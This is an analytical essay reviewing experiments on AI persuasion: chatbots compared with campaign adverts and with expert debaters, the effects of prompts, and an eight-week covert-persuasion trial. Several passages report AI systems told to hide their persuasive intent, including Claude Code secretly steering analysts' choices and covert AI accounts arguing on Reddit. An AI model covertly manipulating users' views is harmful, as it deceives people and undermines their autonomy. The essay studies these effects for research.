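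The best evidence for improvement comes from Grok 4, the only model in both the August and November experiments. The table shows each model's effect as a percentage of Grok's in the same experiment, using only the positions that chatbots argued for in both experiments.

| Company | Tuition fees: August | Tuition fees: November | Minimum wage: August | Minimum wage: November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
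| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | 119% | 164% | 125% | 159% |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then 3) | 111% | 132% | 111% | 131% |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5) | 101% | 118% | 92% | 137% |

*Derived from the published effects.*

Every newer model did better relative to Grok than its predecessor had. This suggests that the newer models were more persuasive, but the six comparisons aren't independent, because all six percentages would rise if Grok happened to do badly in November. The November figures also come only from people who disagreed with the chatbot, and in the debater contest the stronger persuader's lead was larger among such people.

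General capability doesn't predict the ranking very well. According to the paper, Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, but it was usually the least persuasive model.

### A prompt that helped Claude and hurt GPT

The researchers gave half of the chatbots a plain prompt that only asked them to persuade. The other half got the information prompt, which had worked best in the large retest of conversations described earlier. Averaged across models, the information prompt made little difference, partly because it helped some models and hurt others.

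| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4's gain is well within the margin of error, although it was clearer on the five-point scale. GPT-4.1's loss is harder to attribute to chance, with an interval from about −7.6 to −1.2. GPT-5 also did worse with the information prompt, on both issues and on both sides of each. Yet the same prompt had made GPT-4o more persuasive, so a prompt's effect on one model may not carry over to another, even from the same company.

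To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the November conversations for ten persuasive strategies, on a scale from 1 to 5. With the information prompt, GPT-5 cited far more evidence (rated 4.8 against 1.8), but it asked fewer questions about the person, hedged more and was less likely to urge them to act. Attitudes shifted more in conversations with more calls to action, but not in those with more evidence.

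These correlations could easily mislead. A chatbot may call for action because it has already persuaded someone, or argue harder because the person is resisting. In one example from the paper, the chatbot tells someone to contact their representatives only after saying it is glad that they agree. The prompts also differed in other ways. The plain prompt asked for concise replies, while the information prompt told the model to hide its aim of persuading. A technical fault lost the GPT-4.1 transcripts, so nobody can check what that model did differently.

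Whatever the cause, the choice of prompt changed the ranking. GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four November models with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. GPT-4.1 with the information prompt came close to producing another null result against the advert. Its effect on tuition fees was 16.0 points and the advert's was 13.5, a difference that is not significant. A team that had tested only that model and prompt could have reported that chatbots still did no better than campaign adverts, even though other chatbots clearly did better in the same month with the same audience.

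Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a null or weak result from one prompt will hold for another model, or even for the same model with a different prompt. Nor should they assume that a successful prompt will work on other models, since the prompt that worked best on last year's models may make this year's less persuasive.

### Designing a clean retest

To show that better models caused the change, researchers would have to run the old model beside the new one. They would randomly assign people from the same pool, in the same weeks, to six groups on each issue:

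| Group | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Old model, old prompt | Repeats the original test on the new audience |
| New model, old prompt | Shows what the new model adds |
| Old model, new prompt | Shows what the new prompt adds |
| New model, new prompt | Shows whether the new prompt suits the new model better |
| The original advert | Shows whether the advert's effect has changed |
| Unrelated video | Supplies the control group |

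The issues, the side the chatbot argues for, the time limit and the survey questions should stay the same. A limit on reply length should count as part of the prompt, so that researchers can measure the effect of removing it. Adding several other adverts would show whether the chatbot beats adverts in general or only one that has stopped working. An unrelated chat of the same length would separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending several minutes in conversation.

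Using the same prompts for both models isn't entirely fair, because a prompt may suit one better than the other. Researchers could also test each model with its own best prompt, chosen in a pilot with different participants. That test would show what a competent operator could get from each model, while comparing the six groups above would show where any difference came from.

Such a test is feasible. Given the spread of answers in the August experiment, detecting a 3-point difference between two groups with 80% probability takes roughly 2,000 people in each. Six groups would need about 12,000 people for one issue, slightly fewer than took part in August. Keeping the old model available is harder, because companies withdraw their models. An open-weight model, which researchers can store and run again in every later test, would be a more dependable baseline than Grok 4.

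## AI against human persuaders: from parity to an advantage over experts

Comparing AI with people is a harder test than comparing it with adverts, because a person can change their argument when the listener objects. For several years the usual result was a tie, but in 2026 AI beat champion debaters and every other group of people the researchers recruited.

### A tie with human writers

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. The company had three people write about 250 words in support of each of 56 claims, on subjects where few people have fixed views, such as the ethics of space exploration, and promised a bonus to the most persuasive writer. Five Claude models wrote arguments for the same claims. Each of the 3,832 participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and then rated the claim again.

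The human arguments moved readers most, but the difference between them and those of Claude 3 Opus, the newest model, was not statistically significant. Anthropic didn't publish a confidence interval for the difference. If Opus wrote one argument for each claim and prompt, the comparison used about 500 ratings of human arguments and 670 of Opus's. Assuming that readers' shifts had a standard deviation of 1 point, the minimum detectable effect was about 0.17 points on the seven-point scale. Most readers moved by one point or not at all, so a gap of that size could be a sizeable share of the whole effect.

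The comparison tested neither side at its best. Anthropic averaged Opus's results over four prompts, while a determined operator would have used only the best one. The most persuasive prompt overall let models invent facts. The human writers were not experts, and Anthropic acknowledged that experts might be more persuasive than both them and the AI.

Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 against human persuasion experts in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. GPT-4 wrote messages on divisive American issues, sometimes posing as a supporter of a political party. Among 4,955 participants, its messages rivalled the experts' in persuasiveness and were more persuasive on some issues. Posing as a partisan made no significant difference.

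Anthropic also found that each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before. Despite its null result, a reader in 2024 therefore had some reason to expect the next model to be more persuasive than the human writers. The 24-model study gave a reason to doubt this, at least for short messages.

### What a pooled average can hide

In a meta-analysis published in December 2025, Hölbling and colleagues pooled seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders or human-made messages, with 12 usable estimates and 17,422 participants. AI's pooled advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If attitudes have a standard deviation of about 28 points on a 100-point scale, as they did in similar experiments described earlier, the top of that interval is only about 2.6 points.

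This null is precise only as an estimate of the average across studies, and results differed between studies. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, was 76%. Assuming that all 12 estimates carried equal weight, I calculate from the published figures that AI's true advantage in a new comparison could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations. That range extends from a human advantage of nearly 6 points to an AI advantage of 7.

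One of the seven studies, *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, did find a clear difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and paid human persuaders tried to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz, and Claude succeeded significantly more often with both. Nearly half of the pooled participants came from the comparison between Claude and video adverts, in which the "human" was a recording.

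| Models | Estimates | Participants | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 5 | 6,969 | All single messages |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1,334 | Two single messages, two conversations |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 9,119 | All conversations |

*Totals derived from the published list of studies.*

An average over models of different dates need not describe any of them. Suppose that five successive models have true advantages over people of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 points. The average is zero, but the newest model is 4 points ahead. More generally, suppose that the advantage grows by r points a year, that researchers ran their studies evenly over T years, and that d years have passed since the last one. The average then lags behind the newest model by

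$$\text{lag} = r\left(\frac{T}{2} + d\right)$$

The pooled studies span about 4 years (T), from 2021 to 2025, and the meta-analysis appeared about 0.6 years (d) after its search ended in May 2025. Its average therefore reflected AI's standing against human persuaders roughly 2.6 years before publication (T/2 + d). This lag causes no error if AI's advantage is not changing (r = 0), but at a hypothetical rate of 2 points a year, the average would understate the newest model's advantage by about 5 points.

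New evidence also moves an average slowly. If twelve estimates averaged 0.02 standard deviations, adding a thirteenth of 0.3 would raise the simple average only to 0.04.

The pooled data can't show how fast models improved. When Hölbling and colleagues added the studies in order of date, the average moved from slightly favouring people to slightly favouring AI. But every GPT-3 estimate came from a single message and every Claude estimate from a conversation, so newer models also tended to be tested in longer formats. After adjustment for format and subject, the GPT-3 family appeared 0.22 standard deviations more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, which is hard to believe. That analysis estimated six quantities from 12 data points, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit noise.

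The newest comparison in a format close to the one being forecast is a better guide than the pooled figure, if the study is large enough.

### The contest with experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with expert human persuaders in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, first released in June 2026. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each conversation was about one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age. A web platform randomly matched each participant with an AI or with a human persuader who was logged in at the same time. Participants did not know whether they were talking to an AI or a person.

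To find people who could beat the AI, the researchers held a four-round tournament before the main contest. Over three weeks, 1,154 online workers competed in 9,475 conversations. The most persuasive workers in each round advanced to the next, and roughly the top tenth were invited to face the AI. These are the "selected laypeople" in the table below.

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue for, and the other human groups had to use the same positions. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

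All the groups except the random laypeople competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned up to about £15 per conversation, depending on how close their effect came to the AI's.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
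| Selected laypeople | £24 an hour, about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

These results are far outside what a reader might have expected from the pooled interval. Weak effort or poor incentives can't easily explain them. AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. In the first two experiments, more people dropped out of conversations with humans than with AI. This could have biased the comparison, but AI stayed ahead even under the least favourable assumptions about the people who left.

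The size of the AI's lead over debaters is less certain than the table suggests. The lead was 4.6 points when the researchers pooled the experiments to estimate the AI's effect, but 6.0 points when they estimated the effect separately for each experiment.

The researchers also looked for individuals who could match the AI. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average of 13.9 in the first two experiments. They put the chance that a new recruit from any group would beat the AI below 0.1%. I would not rely on that figure for debaters, because each debater had only about 20 conversations. The estimated variation in skill among debaters was zero, which can't be right, so the researchers used an estimate from all the groups combined. An exceptional persuader might exist outside the sample, but the study gives no sign of one.

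#### Real donations

In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023, so the cause suited them. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

According to the June version of the paper, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.4 pence relative to a neutral chat and Claude raised it by 17.2 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence (interval 6.4 to 15.1). The paper's summary that AI was "nearly 3x more effective" is much less certain than this difference, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 0.0 to 12.8 pence. The ratio could be very large if their true effect was near the bottom of that range, or less than two if it was near the top.

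Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. Any advantage in warmth that professional fundraisers have did not show in typed messages.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap by coaching the debaters and limiting the AI, as described earlier. The coaching took two four-hour sessions. The debaters practised against the AI and could read its instructions. They could also pick any point in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written in their place.

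The debaters changed their style, writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more checkable factual claims. But their 1-point gain in persuasion could have been due to chance.

Even so, the AI's lead fell by 1.9 points, from 6.0 to 4.1, which is nearly twice the debaters' gain. The rest of the drop came from the AI being about 0.9 points less persuasive in the second experiment, which coaching can't have caused.

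Slowing the AI and shortening its replies had a much clearer effect. In the first experiment, debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the AI sent 294 almost instantly. The researchers then limited the AI in some conversations to about 51 words per reply, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds. These limits made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted version, erasing its lead over the coached debaters.

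The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to throughput, or how fast a persuader can produce written content. High throughput lets an AI fit more facts into each conversation. The participants' ratings support this explanation. Restricting the AI took about 12 points each off its scores for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned. Its scores for understanding and enjoyment fell by only 6 to 7 points, and people found the restricted AI more humanlike.

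The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. Length is the more likely cause, since a person who waits an extra minute for the same 294 words still gets all the facts. But long waits might also make people lose interest.

#### Do more facts explain the whole lead?

The fact counts allow a rough check of this explanation. Tripling the AI's checkable claims, from about 12 per conversation to 37, went with a gain of about 4 points. Coaching raised the debaters' count from about 3.0 to 4.6. If the same relationship held for them, coaching should have added about 1.6 points. That is well inside the interval for coaching and too small for that comparison to detect reliably, so coaching may have worked much as the explanation predicts, only on a small scale.

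The comparison between the coached debaters and the restricted AI fits less well. The AI made about 2.6 times as many claims as the debaters, which should have put it 3.6 points ahead, but the two tied, and the interval excludes an AI lead of more than 1.6 points. The debaters therefore seem to have been more persuasive per claim.

The researchers' own regression supports this. After adjusting for the number of claims, and with the restricted AI included, it put humans ahead of AI by 1.4 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. Debaters may choose better facts or make better use of each one. The AI seems to lead because it makes many more claims, which more than offsets the smaller effect of each.

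### Reading the earlier ties again

The results of slowing the AI suggest another explanation for earlier null results. Anthropic compared texts of about 250 words, and seven of the 12 estimates in the meta-analysis came from single messages. When each side writes one short text, the reader can't see that a person spent an hour on a paragraph that an AI writes in seconds, and writing faster doesn't let either side add more facts.

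A tie under those conditions was weak evidence about what the same model could do if it could write more. This doesn't show that the older models would have beaten experts in long conversations. Nobody has tested GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus in the 2026 contest with and without the length limit, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the models and how much from the format.

By the same reasoning, AI and human persuaders may tie again wherever messages have to be short. Text messages, short social media posts and replies with a word limit prevent an AI from using its extra facts. In *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026), who co-wrote Anthropic's 2024 study, calls the June results "definitive" and describes the limits that produced a tie as artificial. Clark is right that nobody has to limit a chatbot that way, but 51 words is a normal length for a message between people, and many real campaigns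 use channels where nobody would read 294 words.

Matching coached champions at the same short length is also a strong performance, and an operator can run thousands of copies of the AI at once. A campaign that chose AI because it is cheap would lose little by keeping its messages short.

At least one other recent comparison found no clear winner. *This House Debates AI* describes 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate was in the Oxford style, a formal contest for and against a motion, with six turns and five judges. The AI won 51.2% of the time. The 95% interval would be about 41% to 61% if all five judges of a debate always agreed, and about 47% to 56% if their votes were independent.

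The AI still ranked sixth out of 21 on average score, ahead of 15 of the people. The judges rated the quality of the debating, not whether it changed their minds, and the model was well over a year older than some of those in the 2026 contest. The result shows that a strong model doesn't automatically beat skilled people in every kind of argument, but it is weak evidence about the newest models.

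### Beyond typed conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, which probably put their human experts at a disadvantage, because debaters and canvassers earn their living or reputation by speaking. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including time for reading and thinking. Ordinary speech runs at around 150 words a minute, and an AI that talked much faster would be hard to follow. A spoken contest would therefore remove most of the AI's advantage in speed, and debaters might win it if they do persuade more with each claim.

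That is a guess, and some evidence is against it. The researchers cite experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and skilled, nonjudgmental listening added nothing to the persuasive effect of video conversations. Still, a later version of the paper rightly limits the claim in its title to "text-based dialogue".

The participants were also unusually attentive. They earned about £12 an hour and had to stay in the conversation for at least two turns. Someone with time to read seven long replies can take in 37 facts, but someone glancing at a phone may not. The AI's lead could shrink among distracted people even if they read its first message.

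The choice of issues is less of a worry, since it may have led the study to understate the AI's lead. The debaters picked positions they expected to argue well and had weeks to prepare. On an unfamiliar topic with no notice, a person would probably do worse, while a language model's performance would drop much less.

Most experiments test people who have never used the AI system, and experience with it could make it more or less persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions in a row with the same adviser. In the experiment that compared advisers, people followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and other participants' advice 65% of the time. The human advisers were not experts, but this is further evidence that AI has an advantage over ordinary people, here on questions with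 correct answers rather than political opinions.

Jones and colleagues also found that feedback could weaken the AI's influence. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model only 21% of the time if it had always been wrong, compared with 67% if it had always been right. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong model 48% of the time, and a model's record made no detectable difference. People seldom get quick, agreed answers to political questions, so a political chatbot might keep its influence even if many of its claims were false.

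Most published criticism concerns influence outside the experiment. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI can persuade people but argues that turning this into real-world influence may be harder. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that persuasion in studies does not translate to the world, because AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen.

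Hackenburg and colleagues had already conceded much of this in the June paper, noting that exposure varies far more between pieces of digital content than persuasiveness does, so reaching people can matter more than arguing well. The objection is a good one against forecasts of mass influence but weaker against the comparison with experts, because human persuaders also need people to listen, and a canvasser can knock on only one door at a time.

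## Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot: almost no effect

An experiment that pays people to hear an argument can't show how often they would hear it otherwise. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which appeared on 26 November 2026, Kalla (2026) gave people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and waited for the subject to come up. Kalla had also worked on both comparisons between chatbots and campaign adverts. The preregistered experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

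| Group | What the chatbot did | Shift in attitude | Shift on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | Argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally, without revealing its aim | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| Unmodified chatbot | Behaved normally | Control | Control |
| Unmodified chatbot, then overt persuasion | Behaved normally, then held one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

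One open conversation did more than ten times as much as eight weeks of quiet argument.

### How precise is the result?

Kalla's abstract gives the covert effect without a confidence interval, but a rough one can be estimated from the sample size. If the groups were equal, each had about 1,053 people, and the standard error of the difference between two groups is √(2/1,053), or 0.044 standard deviations. The 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would narrow it. When planning their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed that earlier attitudes would explain 45% of the variation in later ones, and the same figure here would give an interval from −0.03 to 0.10.

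Both intervals include zero, so this is probably a fairly informative null result. The largest covert effect compatible with the data is about a third of the overt effect. The result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 standard deviations if Kalla adjusted for earlier attitudes, and would narrowly fail if not.

Dropout could make the result less certain, and the abstract doesn't report how many people left. If a third of each group left, the unadjusted interval would widen only slightly, from ±0.09 to about ±0.10. Dropout would be a much bigger problem if people left because their chatbot kept contradicting them, since the final survey would then miss those who had heard the most arguments.

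Whether one percentage point is a small effect depends on who is persuading. A one-point shift would be a poor return for a campaign that had to build a chatbot and find users for it. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week. If a company that runs one covertly shifted 100 million users by one point, a million people would change their answer on that policy, though many might not change their vote.

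### Why the overt conversation matters

The third group's overt conversation served as a positive control. It moved the same kind of people on the same policy by 21 points, or about eight standard errors. That makes it unlikely that the covert result arose because people's views on this policy were too firm to change, the survey questions were too crude to register a change, or the sample was too small. The 21-point effect is also close to those in the November 2025 test of newer chatbots, which moved people by 12 to 19 points against their existing views.

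We can't tell from the overt conversation whether the covert chatbot had much chance to argue. Someone who spends eight weeks asking for recipes and help with spreadsheets may never mention economic policy, which would leave the chatbot nothing to respond to. Many people may never have seen the covert arguments, or they may have seen them and not been persuaded.

### Exposure multiplied by effect

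A simple equation separates the two possibilities:

$$\text{influence} = \text{exposure} \times \text{effect per exposure}$$

A person's exposure is the number of times the chatbot argued with them about the policy, and the effect per exposure is the average lasting change from each time. Chen and colleagues similarly separated receiving a message from accepting it.

The covert effect was about 9% of the overt one (0.034 / 0.36). On the policy question, the ratio was closer to 5%, though rounding makes that figure imprecise. We can't tell from either ratio which factor was small. The three invented cases below all produce the published average. For simplicity, they count each person as either exposed or not.

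| Case | People who heard the covert arguments | Effect on each of them | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic rarely arose | 9% | 0.36 | 0.034 |
| Both factors were modest | 31% | 0.11 | 0.034 |
| The topic arose for everybody | 100% | 0.034 | 0.034 |

*Effects in standard deviations.*

In the first case, covert persuasion works as well as overt persuasion on anyone who hears it, so a topic that came up more often would produce a much larger effect. In the last case, it barely works even on people who hear it.

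The researchers could use the chatbot's logs to distinguish between these cases. They would need to count how many people in each group raised the policy, then compare the covert group with the unmodified group among those people only. The comparison would be fair if the two chatbots behaved alike until the topic came up, because the covert instructions could not have influenced who raised it. If 10% of people raised the topic, there would be about 105 in each group, and the interval would extend 0.27 standard deviations either side of the estimate, which would be enough to tell the first case from the last but little else.

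#### How much could fading explain?

The two treatments also differed in timing. Some of the covert arguments were almost eight weeks old by the final survey, while the effect of the overt conversation had no time to fade if the survey came straight after it.

Earlier follow-ups give an idea of how much this matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that at least 36% of the AI's effect remained after a month in the large retest, and 14% after a median of ten months in the contest with experts. Suppose 14% of each covert effect is permanent and the rest fades steadily, so that 36% of the whole effect is left after a month. If the arguments were spread evenly over the eight weeks, about 45% of their combined effect would have survived to the end.

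Without any fading, the covert effect would then have been about 0.075 standard deviations, a fifth of the overt one. Fading might therefore explain only a factor of two in the tenfold gap between the effects.

This calculation assumes that repeated exposures add up. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers and pundits have generally taken this for granted about partisan media. Hearing the same case a fifth time could easily persuade people less than hearing it the first time.

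### Does hiding the aim weaken the argument?

Other experiments made sure that people heard the AI's arguments, so they better measure the effect of each exposure. Secrecy seems to both help and hurt persuasion, in different ways.

Hiding the intent to persuade can help because people are less wary. Telling people about the chatbot's instructions roughly halved its effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. But Costello and colleagues found no clear change when they told participants that the AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory. The warning made the fall in belief 1.8 points smaller, with a credible interval from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. This range is compatible with the warning halving the effect or doing nothing.

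Secrecy can make a chatbot less persuasive because a model that has to look neutral can't push as hard. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) measured how often people chose a sponsored product after a chatbot promoted it. When the researchers labelled the sponsored products and warned people about the promotion, 55.5% still chose one. When they instead instructed the model to conceal its persuasive intent, 40.7% did. The difference was about 15 points, with an interval from roughly 8 to 22.

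Covert steering can still have a large effect when the subject is certain to come up. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used the company's coding assistant, Claude Code, to help evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farm cooperative. The analysts had to make four technical choices, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the assistant would favour, and nobody told the analysts. They chose the assistant's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if it had no influence. Analysts who had already formed a view abandoned it in 60% of cases when the assistant disagreed and in 6% when it agreed.

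Choosing a statistical method for an imaginary cooperative is very different from holding a political opinion. The researchers also made the assistant's preferences stronger than they would normally be. On the final question, 54% of analysts supported expanding the programme when the assistant was in favour and 36% when it was against. With about 25 analysts on each side, that 18-point gap would have a confidence interval from about −9 to 45, so it is unclear whether the assistant influenced the overall verdict.

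Researchers at the University of Zurich also ran a covert political test outside the laboratory, using AI accounts to argue with people on a Reddit forum where users post their opinions and invite others to change them. A draft reported that the AI did substantially better than human commenters, but after protests the university said the researchers would not publish the results. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) has since examined the accounts' tactics. The unpublished draft is weak evidence. The forum's users had also asked for opposing arguments, so, like the analysts, they were bound to be exposed to them.

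These findings make low exposure the more likely explanation for most of Kalla's null result, although a weaker effect per exposure probably contributed. Evidence from the logs could change that conclusion.

### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies because chatbots cannot force users into overt persuasion. This argument is sound for a campaign that relies on people choosing to sit through a political conversation, because it is a mistake to apply an effect measured among participants to a whole electorate.

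The election experiments are open to the same mistake. Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots changed the voting intentions of about one in ten opposition supporters in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States. The researchers recruited people on gig-work sites and told them they would be talking with an AI. David Rand, a senior author, cautioned that intentions are not votes.

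Simon argues more broadly that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Kalla's results support the claim about attention better than the claim about existing views. Everyone in the experiment already held a view, and one conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, though that change may be harder to sustain.

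*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* explains that attention matters so much because popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If an ordinary message reaches 100 times as many people as one that is three times as persuasive, it has about 33 times the total influence.

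Kalla's experiment covered one economic policy, and the chatbot discussed it only after users raised it. Exposure would be higher for a subject that people ask about constantly, such as their health, or for an election in its final week. An operator could also increase exposure, without improving the model, by letting the chatbot raise the subject itself. But users would then be more likely to notice the attempt to persuade them, and they could switch to another chatbot.

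### Could later systems raise exposure?

A null result caused by low exposure might not hold for later chatbots, even if they argue no better. People may use chatbots for more hours a day, talk to them aloud while driving or cooking, or treat them as companions. Chatbots with memory could return to a subject weeks later.

Longer use alone would probably not make covert persuasion as effective as one overt conversation. Under the same assumptions about fading, a year of covert persuasion would produce an effect of about 0.09 standard deviations, nearly three times the eight-week figure but only a quarter of the effect of the overt conversation. To match that conversation within eight weeks, the covert arguments would have to be about eleven times as frequent or as effective. A person who mentioned the policy once in Kalla's experiment might well mention it eleven times during an election,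 but few people would do so in an ordinary month.

Memory already affects what chatbots tell people about politics, though not in the direction that Kalla tested. For CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), Princeton researchers had 167 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions from their own accounts, with memory on and off. Memory changed the answers more than they usually vary between runs. The answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.08 standard deviations (p = 0.07), which is more likely to reinforce people's views than to reverse them. When users named a priority and asked whom they should have voted for, ChatGPT named a candidate in only 5.5% of answers. These figures are preliminary and cover one product, and the company could change how it behaves with an update.

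Companionship may be more important. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, the UK AI Security Institute described a randomised trial that followed 3,500 people over time. The trial found that relationships with AI systems led to self-reinforcing attachment and to distress at separation. Someone attached to a chatbot will presumably spend more time with it and may trust it more, which would raise both factors in the equation. But the trial measured attachment, and people might become very attached to a companion without ever discussing tax policy with it.

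A model that becomes twice as good at arguing about tariffs doesn't get twice as many questions about them, so one could object that greater capability won't bring it more attention. But a more useful assistant does attract users, and they spend more time with it. The objection therefore applies best to outsiders, such as a campaign or a foreign intelligence service, who have to compete for attention with everything else on a phone. It applies less to the company that runs a popular assistant, or to anyone who secretly gains control of one, because they already have users.

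### What campaigns and propagandists achieved in 2026

The American midterm elections provided some evidence about outsiders. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that several campaigns used chatbots to text voters. The chatbots drew on campaign-approved material and could ask people about their concerns or try to change their minds.

| Sender | Texts sent | Conversations | Conversations per 100 texts |
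|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political, a Democratic firm | Over 3 million | Over 35,000 | About 1.2 |
| Ace Parsi, a candidate in West Virginia | 23,000 | About 400 | 1.7 |

These rates are close to the 0.9% that Chen and colleagues got from their paid adverts on Meta. Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told CBS News that 10% to 20% of people who replied stayed in the conversation for at least an hour. That would be 3,500 to 7,000 people, each with far more exposure than a survey experiment provides, though the percentages come from a firm that sells the service.

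If each of Vector's 35,000 conversations had worked as well as those in the American election experiment, about 1,400 people would have changed their voting intention. Rand reported that about a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month, which would leave fewer than 500 people across all of the firm's campaigns. These estimates are high because they count everyone who replied as a supporter of the other side, when many probably already supported the campaign or were simply curious.

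Persuasion may not be the main benefit to the campaigns. One vendor's system scores each voter from 0 to 100 on support for the candidate, so staff know whom to contact again. Parsi personally called voters whom the chatbot rated as strongly opposed to him. A study that measured only changes in opinion would miss this benefit.

AI-made adverts reached a much larger audience because campaigns paid to run them. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found close to 300 of them by the last weekend of the campaign. Spending on them exceeded $187 million, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of the adverts, but the Democrats won easily.

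Foreign operations had trouble finding an audience. The research firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Saifuddin Ahmed, one of the two researchers who examined the Reddit experiment, told CNA that most small operations would probably fail to reach many people.

### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

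Eight days before Kalla's paper appeared, Tadepalli argued that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, we should expect to see evidence of it working, and he found none.

How much weight that silence deserves depends on how likely we would be to notice a large influence if it existed:

$$\text{strength of the silence} = \frac{\Pr(\text{no sign} \mid \text{little influence})}{\Pr(\text{no sign} \mid \text{large influence})}$$

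Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that AI persuasion already has a large influence on politics. Suppose also that a small influence would leave no visible traces. If a large influence would leave traces 80% of the time, finding none is evidence of absence and should lower the 30% to about 8%. If it would leave traces only 10% of the time, the 30% should fall only to about 28%, because finding none is then little more than an absence of evidence.

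A big, clumsy operation would probably leave traces, because fake accounts have to post in public, adverts appear in spending records, and journalists and security firms are looking for them. The failure to find a successful mass campaign in 2026 is therefore evidence against one. It is much weaker evidence against covert persuasion in private conversations, which outsiders can't see. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told CNA that some attempts may have gone unnoticed, and that targets have reasons to keep quiet.

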